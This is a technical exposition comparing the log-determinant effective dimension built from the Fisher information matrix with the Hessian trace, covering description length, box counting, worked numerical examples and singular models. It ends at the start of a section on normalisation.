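# Effective dimension from the Fisher information matrix, and how it compares with the Hessian trace

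## The Fisher matrix, the Hessian and the two questions they answer

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a score of how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Large networks often have more parameters than examples, and many of the parameters hardly matter, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complicated the learned function is. Researchers have proposed many better measures, two of which start from a square matrix with one row and one column per parameter. The *effective dimension* is computed from the Fisher information matrix, a standard object in statistics. The *Hessian trace* is computed from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

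The effective dimension measures capacity, meaning the number of independent ways the network's predictions can change when its weights change. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as counting the parameters that are "truly active", meaning that varying them noticeably changes the model. The Hessian trace measures sensitivity, meaning how much a random nudge to all the weights raises the loss. These are different properties, since a network may have a handful of active directions and be very sensitive along each of them, or have thousands of active directions that are all mild. Papers nevertheless tend to treat the two as competitors (Abbas and colleagues tabulate Hessian-based "sharpness" measures as rivals to their own), partly because the underlying matrices are closely related and are identical under some conditions, though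 these conditions are stricter than much of the literature suggests.

### Three matrices and where their labels come from

An image classifier network receives an image $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible label $y$. It therefore defines a conditional probability distribution $p(y|x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of its $d$ parameters. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p(y|x;\theta)$ over the training examples. Regression can be described the same way, because squared error is, up to constants, the negative log-probability under a Gaussian of fixed variance centred on the network's output.

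The basic ingredient is the log-likelihood gradient,

$$g(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log p(y|x;\theta),$$

a vector of $d$ numbers, one for how fast the log-probability of label $y$ rises with each parameter. Three matrices follow:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|x;\theta)}\left[g g^\top\right], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\left[g g^\top\right], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\left[-\nabla^2_\theta \log p(y|x;\theta)\right].$$

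*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2020) shows that the formulas for the Fisher matrix $F$, the gradient covariance $C$ and the Hessian $H$ differ in the distribution they average over. $F$ uses inputs from the data but labels from the network's predictions, so it does not use the correct answers. $C$ and $H$ use the labels in the data. The paper classes $F$ and $H$ as curvature matrices and $C$ as a noise matrix, because $C$ measures how much the gradient varies between examples.

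Machine-learning papers often call $C$ the "empirical Fisher". Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, object that $C$ is not a sampling estimate of $F$, because its labels do not come from the model. Statisticians use the same name for $F$ itself when the average runs over a finite sample of inputs, so readers have to check the formula to know which matrix a paper means.

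A model with one parameter makes the difference concrete. Let the label be 0 or 1, let the probability of label 1 be the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, and look at the single input $x=1$ with $\theta = \log 9$, so that $p = 0.9$. The gradient is $(y-p)x$, which is $0.1$ for label 1 and $-0.9$ for label 0. The Fisher matrix, here a single number, weights the squares by the model's own probabilities:

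$$F = 0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09.$$

The gradient covariance $C$ uses the label in the data. As an estimate of $F$, it is nine times too small if that label is 1 ($C = 0.01$) and nine times too large if it is 0 ($C = 0.81$). The Hessian is $p(1-p)x^2 = 0.09$ for either label. $C$ averages $0.09$ only if 90% of the data at this input carry label 1, as the model predicts.

### Why the Fisher matrix is also a Hessian

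$F$ contains only first derivatives, so its link to curvature needs an argument. Differentiating $\log p$ twice gives

$$-\nabla^2 \log p = g g^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

Now average over labels from the model itself. Each label has weight $p$, which cancels the denominator, and the last term becomes the sum of $\nabla^2 p$ over all labels. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so the second derivative of their sum is zero and the term disappears. What remains is that $F$ equals the average of $-\nabla^2\log p$ under the model's own labels. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, accordingly treats $F$ and $H$ as the same expected Hessian under two different label distributions. (The formula there has a stray minus sign.)

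When the labels come from the data, the cancellation fails, and $H$ equals $C$ minus the data average of $\nabla^2 p / p$. *Beyond Semantic Priors* (2026), a paper on image forensics, derives this decomposition and identifies the second term with model misspecification, the mismatch between the model and the process that generated the data.

Each matrix governs a quadratic approximation. Suppose the weights move by a small step $\delta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, then changes the picture from weights to predictions:

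$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta) \approx \nabla L^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $L$ is the loss. The left-hand formula gives the distance the predictions have moved, right or wrong. The right-hand one gives how much worse they have become on the data.

### The Gauss-Newton split

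A classifier usually produces a vector of raw scores $f(x,\theta)$, one per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Applying the chain rule twice to the cross-entropy loss splits the Hessian in two:

$$H = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J\right]}_{G} \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla^2_\theta f_k\Big].$$

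Here $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The first part, $G$, is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network's scores as linear in the parameters. The second part contains the curvature of the network, weighted by the prediction errors.

For softmax with cross-entropy, $G$ and $F$ are the same matrix. The log-likelihood gradient is $J^\top(y-p)$, and when the labels come from the model, the covariance of $y$ is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Each example therefore contributes $J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$ to $F$, which is the same term that *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives for $G$. Martens proves the equality for every exponential-family output in its natural parameters, which includes squared error with fixed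 variance. The proof does not cover a network that outputs both the mean and the log-variance of a Gaussian, where the loss need not be convex in those outputs and the usual $G$ is undefined.

The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ depends on where the network ends and the loss begins. The standard version treats the softmax as part of the loss. Kunstner and colleagues show that $G$ equals $H$ if the whole network counts as part of the loss, and equals $C$ if the network's output is taken to be the probability of the correct label.

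### When F equals H

Let $q_k(x)$ be the true frequency of class $k$ at input $x$. Averaging the error term over the labels at each input leaves

$$H - F = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k \big(p_k(x) - q_k(x)\big)\,\nabla^2_\theta f_k(x)\Big].$$

The two matrices are equal exactly when this average is zero. Barring accidental cancellation, that happens only if the model's predictions match the data distribution, so that $p=q$, or if the second derivatives of the loss do not depend on the label. Thomas and colleagues state both conditions. The second holds in logistic regression, where the scores are linear in the parameters. When $p=q$, $C$ also equals the other two matrices, but linear scores alone do not guarantee this, as the logistic example showed.

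Being at a minimum of the loss satisfies neither condition. At a minimum the average gradient vanishes, which means that errors at different inputs cancel when weighted by first derivatives. They need not cancel when weighted by second derivatives. Consider a regression model with one parameter whose output is $\theta$ at one input and $\theta^2$ at another, with targets $-1$ and $2$ and the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. No value of $\theta$ hits both targets. The loss has two minima, and simple differentiation gives:

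| | Local minimum, $\theta = 1$ | Global minimum, $\theta \approx -1.37$ |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | 2.5 | 4.23 |
| $H$ | 1.5 | 4.10 |
| $C$ | 4.0 | 0.13 |

$F$, $H$ and $C$ differ widely at the poor minimum. At the good minimum, $F$ and $H$ are within about 3% of each other, but $C$ is close to zero because it shrinks with the square of the errors.

Papers often skip this condition. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) use the Fisher matrix to estimate the Hessian trace along low-loss paths between trained networks, and they claim in the appendix that the two matrices coincide "at any minimum". Their derivation assumes that the expected log-probability is zero there, which is true only if the model assigns probability 1 to every label. They also define the matrix using labels from the dataset, so it is $C$ in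 the notation used here. In the main text they add that the model should be "well-calibrated", but calibration in the usual sense is not enough. It means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time overall, whereas the equality requires correct probabilities at each input.

The missing condition holds in some settings. In *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025), a second network generates the labels and the trained network can reproduce it, so $H=F$ at the global optimum. With real data the condition may not hold, and high accuracy does not show that it does. In a logistic-regression demonstration by Kunstner and colleagues, the misspecified models reached at least 85% accuracy, while the correctly specified one reached 73%. According to *Affect and Effect* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions from brain recordings,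 noise and misspecification can make even the true $F$ a poor proxy for $H$ in practice.

The remaining defence is that large networks fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes the errors tiny. For squared error this works. For cross-entropy it works less well than it appears. With two classes, one parameter and probability $p$ on the correct label, the Hessian is

$$H = p(1-p)\,(f')^2 - (1-p)\,f''.$$

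The first term is $F$. Both terms shrink in proportion to the remaining error $1-p$, so $F$ and $H$ get closer largely because both approach zero, and their ratio need not approach 1.

A ReLU unit outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so it is piecewise linear. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) shows that for feedforward networks with piecewise-linear units, the diagonal blocks of $H$, one per layer, equal those of $G$ wherever the derivatives exist. For example, a network with one hidden unit can have output $b\max(0,ax)$, which equals $abx$ while the unit is on. The second derivatives of $abx$ in $a$ alone and in $b$ alone are zero, but the mixed derivative is $x$. The error term therefore has only off-diagonal entries, which don't contribute to the trace. So for such a network with cross-entropy loss, $H$ and $F$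 have the same trace even when the fit is bad, though their eigenvalues can differ.

In ReLU networks, only the diagonal blocks of $H$ and $G$ are equal, although Martens remarks that the full matrices are. For the two-layer case with squared error, *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between $H$ and $G$ across layers by the average product of error size and input size. In its experiment, the largest eigenvalues of $H$ and $G$ stayed close after the first 100 updates.

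### Eigenvalues, trace, determinant and rank

For any direction $v$ of length 1 in parameter space, $v^\top F v$ is the average of $(v^\top g)^2$, the squared rate at which log-probabilities change as the weights move along $v$. An eigenvector of $F$ is a direction that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is this average along that direction. A step of length $s$ along it changes the predictions by a divergence of about $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$, so a direction with $\lambda = 0$ leaves them unchanged to second order. The eigenvalues of $F$ are never negative because they are averages of squares, whereas $H$ can have negative eigenvalues away from a minimum.

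The set of eigenvalues is the spectrum, which can be summarized by three quantities. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, the determinant is their product, and the rank is the number that are not zero. For example, three matrices with eigenvalues 5 and 5, 9 and 1, and 10 and 0 all have trace 10, but their determinants are 25, 9 and 0, and the last has rank 1. Unlike the trace, the determinant depends heavily on how sensitivity is spread over directions, and it is zero whenever one direction is flat.

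### What the spectrum looks like

In real networks the eigenvalues of $F$ are extremely uneven. The classic theoretical account is *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019), which analyses networks with random weights in the limit of large layer width $M$. The mean eigenvalue falls like $1/M$, the variance stays of order 1, and the largest eigenvalue grows like $M$. Since the number of parameters grows like $M^2$, the trace grows like $M$, at the same rate as its largest term. Up to constants, a network with layers a thousand units wide has a million parameters, a typical eigenvalue of a thousandth or less, and a top eigenvalue near a thousand. The number of eigenvalues above any fixed threshold is at most of order $M$, a vanishing fraction of the total. Simulations at finite width agreed with the formulas. However, the theory describes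 untrained networks and treats the weights in the forward and backward passes as independent.

Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, measured the spectrum of $F$ while training ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They computed $F$ from 1,500 images, summing over all ten possible labels weighted by the network's own probabilities. This estimate has rank at most 15,000, so it can't measure most of the 270,000 directions, but the shape of the spectrum stabilised as they added images. Ten eigenvalues, as many as there are classes, were far larger than the rest. The others formed a long tail in which the density of eigenvalues was close to $1/\lambda$.

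The tail developed during training, as moderate eigenvalues became rarer and small ones more common. When Bauer and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise them, moderate and large eigenvalues became more common instead, and the smallest became rarer. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) reports the same contrast for a network of 7,154 parameters on handwritten digits, though for $C$ rather than $F$. The eigenvalues of $C$ dropped quickly on real data but showed almost no decay on random labels or random images. The spectrum therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture.

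$F$ also depends on the inputs it is averaged over, even though it needs no correct labels. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a ResNet-20 to perfect training accuracy, and computed the exact Fisher matrix one layer at a time. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights along the top few eigenvectors. In the first layer, keeping about 45 eigenvectors was enough for nearly full accuracy on real photographs, while the network still got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, the top 5% or so of directions carried almost all the useful information but did not separate photographs from noise. In a second experiment, they corrupted a tenth of the training labels instead of adding noise images. For a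 late convolutional layer, the top eigenvectors separated real learning from memorisation well when $F$ was averaged over clean examples only, and less well when it was averaged over the full training set.

A density of $1/\lambda$ puts as many eigenvalues between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.001 and 0.01, and the same number in each lower factor of ten. The few class-related eigenvalues stand apart, but below them there is no gap between active and inactive directions. The number of active directions therefore depends on the choice of threshold, which has to be based on something other than the spectrum, such as the amount of data.

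## How the log-determinant effective dimension is built

The log-determinant effective dimension (ED) uses the number of observations to set its threshold for the eigenvalues of $F$. Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues introduced the measure in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (2020). They reasoned that a finite dataset shows a model only at limited resolution, so directions too weak to detect at that resolution should not count. Their derivation starts from a theory of data compression and ends with counting boxes.

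### Complexity as a code length

Minimum description length is a principle for choosing between statistical models: prefer the one that gives the shortest description of the data. An ideal code spends a length of $-\log p$ on an outcome of probability $p$, so a model that makes the data probable also makes them short to describe. Let $x^n$ be a dataset of $n$ observations and $\hat\theta(x^n)$ the parameters that fit it best. One would like a code that always achieves the length $-\log P(x^n|\hat\theta(x^n))$, whichever dataset turns up. No such code exists, because these best-fit probabilities add up to more than 1 over all possible datasets. Dividing each of them by their sum repairs this, at the same extra cost for every dataset:

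$$\mathrm{COMP}_n = \log \sum_{x^n} P\big(x^n\,|\,\hat\theta(x^n)\big).$$

This excess is the complexity of the model. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed twice. The highest probability that any bias gives is 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails, and 1/4 for each of the two mixed sequences, so the sum is 2.5. If the bias is known, the sum is 1 and the complexity is zero. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that for a model containing $M$ distributions, the sum approaches $M$ as $n$ grows and the data become sufficient to tell the distributions apart. The sum is therefore roughly the number of distributions that can be distinguished with $n$ observations.

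Few models allow the sum to be computed directly. Jorma Rissanen's expansion of 1996 approximates it for a model with $d$ parameters in a space $\Theta$:

$$\mathrm{COMP}_n \approx \frac d2\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\int_\Theta\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

*Minimum Description Length codes are critical* (2018) gives a short derivation. Near its peak, the likelihood of a dataset looks like a Gaussian bump in $\theta$, with height $P(x^n|\hat\theta)$ and a width that shrinks as $nF$ grows. The volume under the bump is the height times $(2\pi/n)^{d/2}/\sqrt{\det F}$. Solving for the height gives

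$$P(x^n|\hat\theta) \approx \Big(\frac{n}{2\pi}\Big)^{d/2}\int_\Theta P(x^n|\theta)\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

Now sum over all datasets. For each fixed $\theta$ the probabilities $P(x^n|\theta)$ sum to 1, and the logarithm of what remains is Rissanen's expansion.

For the coin, $F = 1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ and the integral equals $\pi$, so the formula puts the number of distinguishable coins at $\sqrt{\pi n/2}$. That is 12.5 for a hundred tosses, against an exact sum of 13.2. (The tutorial inverts the Fisher information in this example, which makes its complexity 3 bits too small. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, have it the right way up.)

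### Complexity as a volume

The two terms of the expansion combine into one. Let $g = \frac{n}{2\pi}F$. The determinant of a $d\times d$ matrix picks up a constant factor $d$ times, so $\sqrt{\det g} = (n/2\pi)^{d/2}\sqrt{\det F}$ and

$$\frac d2\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\int_\Theta\sqrt{\det F}\,d\theta = \log\int_\Theta\sqrt{\det g}\,d\theta.$$

The right-hand side is the logarithm of a volume. A matrix like $g$ can serve as a metric (a rule for measuring distance) that gives a small step $\delta$ the squared length $\delta^\top g\,\delta$. Since $\delta^\top F\delta$ is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this distance tracks how far the predictions move rather than how far the weights move. Distances grow with more data because smaller differences become detectable.

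Models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in this volume. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two economic theories of risky choice, each with two parameters, in a simulated experiment with 50 lotteries. Their complexities are 1.88 and 5.12, which correspond to about 7 and 170 distinguishable distributions. When the simpler theory had generated the data, minimum description length selected it 99% of the time, compared with 48% for two standard criteria that penalise only the number of parameters.

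### Resolution and box counting

Suppose two parameter settings differ by $\delta$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. A single observation separates them by a divergence of about $\tfrac12\lambda\delta^2$, and $n$ independent observations separate them by $n$ times as much. The data can tell the settings apart roughly when this total reaches order 1, which happens when $\delta$ is about $1/\sqrt{n\lambda}$. For example, estimating a fair coin's probability of heads from 100 tosses gives a standard error of 0.05, and halving that error takes 400 tosses.

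A code that stores the parameters more finely than $1/\sqrt n$ wastes space. Storing one number between 0 and 1 to that accuracy takes a code length of $\log\sqrt n = \tfrac12\log n$, so $d$ parameters take $\frac d2\log n$, which is the term in Rissanen's formula. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point in terms of divergence. Neighbouring points on a parameter grid with spacing $1/\sqrt n$ are separated by a divergence of order $1/n$, and the best-fitting distribution already differs from the true one by that much.

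Berezniuk and colleagues join this resolution to the box-counting dimension, a standard tool for measuring fractals. Cover a shape with boxes of side $b$ and let $N(b)$ be the number required. A line segment of length 1 needs $1/b$ boxes and a unit square needs $1/b^2$, so the dimension appears as the exponent:

$$\dim = \lim_{b\to0}\frac{\log N(b)}{|\log b|}.$$

Instead of taking the limit, ED uses boxes whose side is the resolution of the data, $b = \sqrt{2\pi/n}$. The $2\pi$ only keeps the formula consistent with Rissanen's. Using a finite box size changes the dimension of thin shapes. A strip of length 1 and width 0.01 needs ten boxes of side 0.1, the same as a line, so its dimension at that scale is 1. With boxes of side 0.001, it needs 10,000, and its dimension is 4/3. The dimension reaches 2 only in the limit as the box size goes to zero.

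### Counting the boxes

For a simple case, let the parameter space be the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ and let $F$ be constant and diagonal, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ and trace $d$. Under the metric $g$, the cube becomes a block whose side in direction $i$ has length

$$a_i = \sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}\lambda_i}.$$

Covering the block with boxes of side 1 takes a whole number of boxes in each direction, so each length rounds up. Berezniuk and colleagues then replace the rounded-up length $\lceil a_i\rceil$ by a smooth function:

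$$\prod_{i=1}^d\lceil a_i\rceil \;\approx\; \prod_{i=1}^d\sqrt{1+a_i^2} \;=\; \sqrt{\det\Big(I+\frac{n}{2\pi}F\Big)}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ approximates the rounding. Without it, the product would be the volume of the block. A single side of length zero would make that volume zero and its logarithm minus infinity, however many strong directions the model has, and a side of length 0.1 would cut the count to a tenth. With the identity, a direction too short to resolve contributes a factor close to 1, because covering it still takes one layer of boxes. A long direction contributes about its length; for example, a length of 10 gives $\sqrt{1+10^2} \approx 10.05$. The smooth factor stays within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the rounded one, and the gap is largest near $a_i=1$, the border between resolved and unresolved directions. Over thousands of borderline directions, these gaps could multiply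 into a large discrepancy.

A direction starts to count when $a_i$ exceeds 1, which means $\lambda_i > 2\pi/n$. The spectrum alone does not determine this threshold, because it depends on $n$.

### The definition of 2020

In a real model $F$ varies with $\theta$, so Berezniuk and colleagues average the box count over the parameter space. With $V_\Theta$ for the volume of $\Theta$, their definition is

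$$\mathrm{ED}_n = \frac{2\log\left(\frac{1}{V_\Theta}\int_\Theta\sqrt{\det\big(I+\frac{n}{2\pi}\bar F(\theta)\big)}\,d\theta\right)}{\log\frac{n}{2\pi}}, \qquad \bar F(\theta) = \frac{d\,V_\Theta}{\int_\Theta\mathrm{tr}\,F(\theta)\,d\theta}\;F(\theta).$$

The 2 in the numerator comes from $|\log b|$ being half of $\log(n/2\pi)$. The rescaling fixes the average trace of $\bar F$ at $d$, so multiplying $F$ by a constant leaves ED unchanged. Similarly, because of the division by $V_\Theta$, enlarging the parameter space leaves ED unchanged when $\bar F$ is constant. Both steps depart from description length, since a larger space or more informative observations raise the complexity in Rissanen's formula.

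### The changes of Abbas and colleagues

Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020), in *The power of quantum neural networks*, replaced $n/2\pi$ by the scale factor

$$\kappa = \frac{\gamma n}{2\pi\log n},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of at most 1. They wanted to prove a generalisation bound, a guarantee that performance on new data stays close to performance on the training data. The proof covers the parameter space with boxes of side $1/\sqrt\kappa$ and adds up, box by box, the chance that the training data misrepresent the true error. The number of boxes grows like $\kappa^{\mathrm{ED}/2}$, roughly a power of $n$. With the original scale, the bound on the chance for a single box would not shrink as $n$ grows, and the total would explode. The extra $\log n$ makes the boxes, and the error that the bound tolerates, somewhat larger. The chance for one box then falls like a power of $1/n$, and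 a small enough $\gamma$ makes it fall faster than the boxes multiply. (The proof takes $\prod\lceil a_i\rceil$ to be at most $\prod\sqrt{1+a_i^2}$, which fails when $a_i$ is just above 1. A constant that grows with $d$ can absorb the error.)

The change lowers the resolution. With $\gamma=1$ and the 60,000 training images that Abbas and colleagues use in their 2021 experiments, $n/2\pi$ is about 9,500 and $\kappa$ is about 870, so the eigenvalue threshold $1/\kappa$ is eleven times higher than in the original definition.

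The *global* effective dimension is otherwise the same as before:

$$\mathrm{ED}_{\text{global}} = \frac{2\log\left(\frac{1}{V_\Theta}\int_\Theta\sqrt{\det\big(I+\kappa\bar F(\theta)\big)}\,d\theta\right)}{\log\kappa}.$$

The 2021 paper also requires $\gamma > 2\pi\log n/n$, which keeps $\kappa$ above 1 and the denominator positive. Some $\gamma$ satisfies this only when $n$ is at least 19. *Quantum Machine Learning for Identifying Transient Events in X-ray Light Curves* (2025) repeats the box-counting derivation for an application in astronomy.

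A global average describes an architecture with all its possible weights, most of which training would never reach. The 2021 paper therefore adds a *local* version for a trained network. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters and $\mathcal B_\varepsilon$ the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around them,

$$\mathcal B_\varepsilon(\theta^*) = \{\theta\in\Theta : \|\theta-\theta^*\|\le\varepsilon\}, \qquad V_\varepsilon = \frac{\pi^{d/2}\varepsilon^d}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}, \qquad \varepsilon > \frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

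where $V_\varepsilon$ is the volume of the ball and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The ball then takes the place of $\Theta$ in both the average and the normalisation:

$$\mathrm{ED}_{\text{local}} = \frac{2\log\left(\frac{1}{V_\varepsilon}\int_{\mathcal B_\varepsilon(\theta^*)}\sqrt{\det\big(I+\kappa\bar F(\theta)\big)}\,d\theta\right)}{\log\kappa}, \qquad \bar F(\theta) = \frac{d\,V_\varepsilon}{\int_{\mathcal B_\varepsilon(\theta^*)}\mathrm{tr}\,F(\theta)\,d\theta}\;F(\theta).$$

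Shrinking the ball does not reduce the count, because the formula divides by $V_\varepsilon$. A lemma in the 2021 paper shows that local ED corresponds to boxes of side $\varepsilon/\sqrt\kappa$, which shrink with the ball. For a small ball, these boxes are far finer than $n$ observations could resolve. In the local version, $n$ therefore sets the resolution relative to the ball, and the link to description length is looser than in the global version.

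If $F$ hardly changes over the region, the average drops out of either definition. Writing $\bar\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of $\bar F$, what remains is a sum over directions:

$$\mathrm{ED} \approx \sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\log(1+\kappa\bar\lambda_i)}{\log\kappa}.$$

An eigenvalue far below $1/\kappa$ adds almost nothing to the sum, and an eigenvalue of 1 adds about one. Eigenvalues in between add a fraction. For example, when $\kappa$ is large, an eigenvalue of $1/\sqrt\kappa$ counts as about half a dimension.

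### A two-parameter example

A regression model with output $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and Gaussian noise of variance 1 has a Fisher matrix $F$ equal to the average of $xx^\top$. This does not depend on $\theta$, so global and local ED are equal. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 99 and 1, then $F$ has eigenvalues 99 and 1. Rescaling the trace from 100 to $d=2$ gives $\bar\lambda_1 = 1.98$ and $\bar\lambda_2 = 0.02$.

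With $n=100$ and $\gamma=1$, the scale factor is $\kappa = 100/(2\pi\times4.605) = 3.456$ and its logarithm is 1.240. Therefore

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{\log(1+6.843)+\log(1+0.069)}{1.240} = \frac{2.060+0.067}{1.240} = 1.71.$$

With $n=10{,}000$, $\kappa$ is 172.8 and its logarithm is 5.152:

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{\log(1+342.1)+\log(1+3.456)}{5.152} = \frac{5.838+1.494}{5.152} = 1.42.$$

ED has fallen, even though the larger dataset resolves the weak direction better. The table separates the two contributions, adds two more values of $n$, and includes a model whose eigenvalues are both 1 for comparison.

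| $n$ | $\kappa$ | Strong direction | Weak direction | ED | ED with equal eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.66 | 0.05 | 1.71 | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| 10,000 | 173 | 1.13 | 0.29 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,520 | 1.07 | 0.58 | 1.66 | 2.00 |

The weak direction's contribution rises from almost zero towards one, as intended. The strong direction's contribution starts at 1.66 and falls, because dividing by $\log\kappa$ exaggerates large eigenvalues when $\kappa$ is small. With equal eigenvalues, ED even exceeds the number of parameters. ED is therefore not a useful count at $n=100$, and Abbas and colleagues warn that the geometric interpretation needs a sufficiently large $n$.

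### The limit of unlimited data

Abbas and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that, as $n \to \infty$, ED tends to the maximal rank of the Fisher matrix, the highest rank that $F(\theta)$ has anywhere in the region. Where $F(\theta)$ has rank $r$, the determinant is a product of $r$ factors $1+\kappa\bar\lambda_i$, and its square root grows like $\kappa^{r/2}$, so the settings with the highest rank dominate the average. Taking the logarithm, doubling it and dividing by $\log\kappa$ leaves the maximal rank plus a term that vanishes like $1/\log\kappa$. If $F$ has full rank, the limit is $d$.

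ED converges so slowly that its limit is a poor guide to its values in practice. A non-zero eigenvalue contributes about $1+\log\bar\lambda/\log\kappa$ once it is resolved. For $\bar\lambda$ equal to one millionth, this reaches 0.9 only when $\kappa$ is about $10^{60}$. In simulations with small networks, Berezniuk and colleagues found that ED stayed well below $d$ even for large $n$. For a network with 55 parameters, ED approached its limit only when $n$ was much larger than 55.

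ED need not rise steadily as $n$ grows. The ratio in the box-counting dimension is not monotone either, which the 2020 paper by Abbas and colleagues illustrates with a tightly wound spiral band. At low resolution the spiral looks like a filled disc, with dimension 2. At medium resolution the windings separate and it looks like a curve, with dimension 1. At high resolution the band's width becomes visible and the dimension returns to 2. The regression example has the same dip without any curved geometry, and there the dip comes only from dividing by $\log\kappa$. Comparisons between models should therefore use several values of $n$, as the 2020 experiments did.

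### Neural networks are not regular models

The tutorial lists several conditions for Rissanen's expansion. The integral of $\sqrt{\det F}$ must be finite, the best-fitting parameters must stay away from the edge of the parameter space, and the model must behave like an exponential family, at least for large $n$. Exponential families include Gaussian and coin-flip models but not mixtures of Gaussians. The tutorial also warns that the approximation is generally valid only if the number of parameters is much smaller than $n$, which is often not true of large networks.

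Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, object to applying Rissanen's expansion to neural networks because they are singular. A model is singular if different parameters can give the same distribution or if $F$ has a zero eigenvalue. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. This gives $F$ a zero eigenvalue almost everywhere, so $\det F$ is zero and the second term of the expansion is minus infinity. Duplicate units and units stuck at a constant output add more zero eigenvalues. The first term also fails, because it penalises every weight equally and so favours shallow networks over deep ones that generalise better. Sun and Nielsen suggest replacing $d$ with the rank of $F$ at the current parameters. When $F$ averages over $N$ inputs and the network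 distinguishes $m$ classes, this rank is at most $N(m-1)$, however large the network is.

The identity matrix keeps ED finite for singular models, so the definition still works. But the derivation doesn't hold for networks, because no one has proved that the quantity under the logarithm approximates a correct code length for them.

Urdshals and colleagues supply a code length that does cover singular models. Their theorem applies when some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution, under further technical conditions. A two-part code, which sends a distribution first and then the data encoded with it, can then describe the data with an excess length of

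$$\ell\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term},$$

where $m$ is now a whole number called the multiplicity. The learning coefficient $\ell$ comes from singular learning theory, which studies such models with algebraic geometry. (The paper writes it as $\lambda$.) It measures how quickly the set of good parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens: the volume of parameters within divergence $t$ of the truth scales like $t^{\ell}$, up to a logarithmic factor. In a regular model that set is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to $\sqrt t$, so $\ell = d/2$ and the theorem gives back Rissanen's leading term. In a singular model $\ell$ is smaller, and the description is shorter than the number of parameters suggests.

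The reply keeps description length usable for networks, but the quantity that replaces $d/2$ is not half of ED. For example, suppose a classifier with one parameter has score $\theta^2x$, and the true value is $\theta=0$. The divergence from the truth grows like $\theta^4$, so the good parameters fill an interval of length proportional to $t^{1/4}$. This gives $\ell=1/4$, which corresponds to half a dimension. But ED tends to 1 on any region around the true parameter, because the rank of $F$ is 0 at that point and 1 everywhere else. The Fisher matrix captures only the quadratic part of the divergence, which is zero at the true parameter.

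Urdshals and colleagues also tested the learning coefficient on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values left at that point rose linearly with the model's estimated learning coefficient, and the linear fits had an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. However, the estimates depend on the settings of the estimation procedure, and the researchers expect them to differ from the true coefficients, which are unknown for large language models.

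## Normalisation, scale and what the log-determinant responds to

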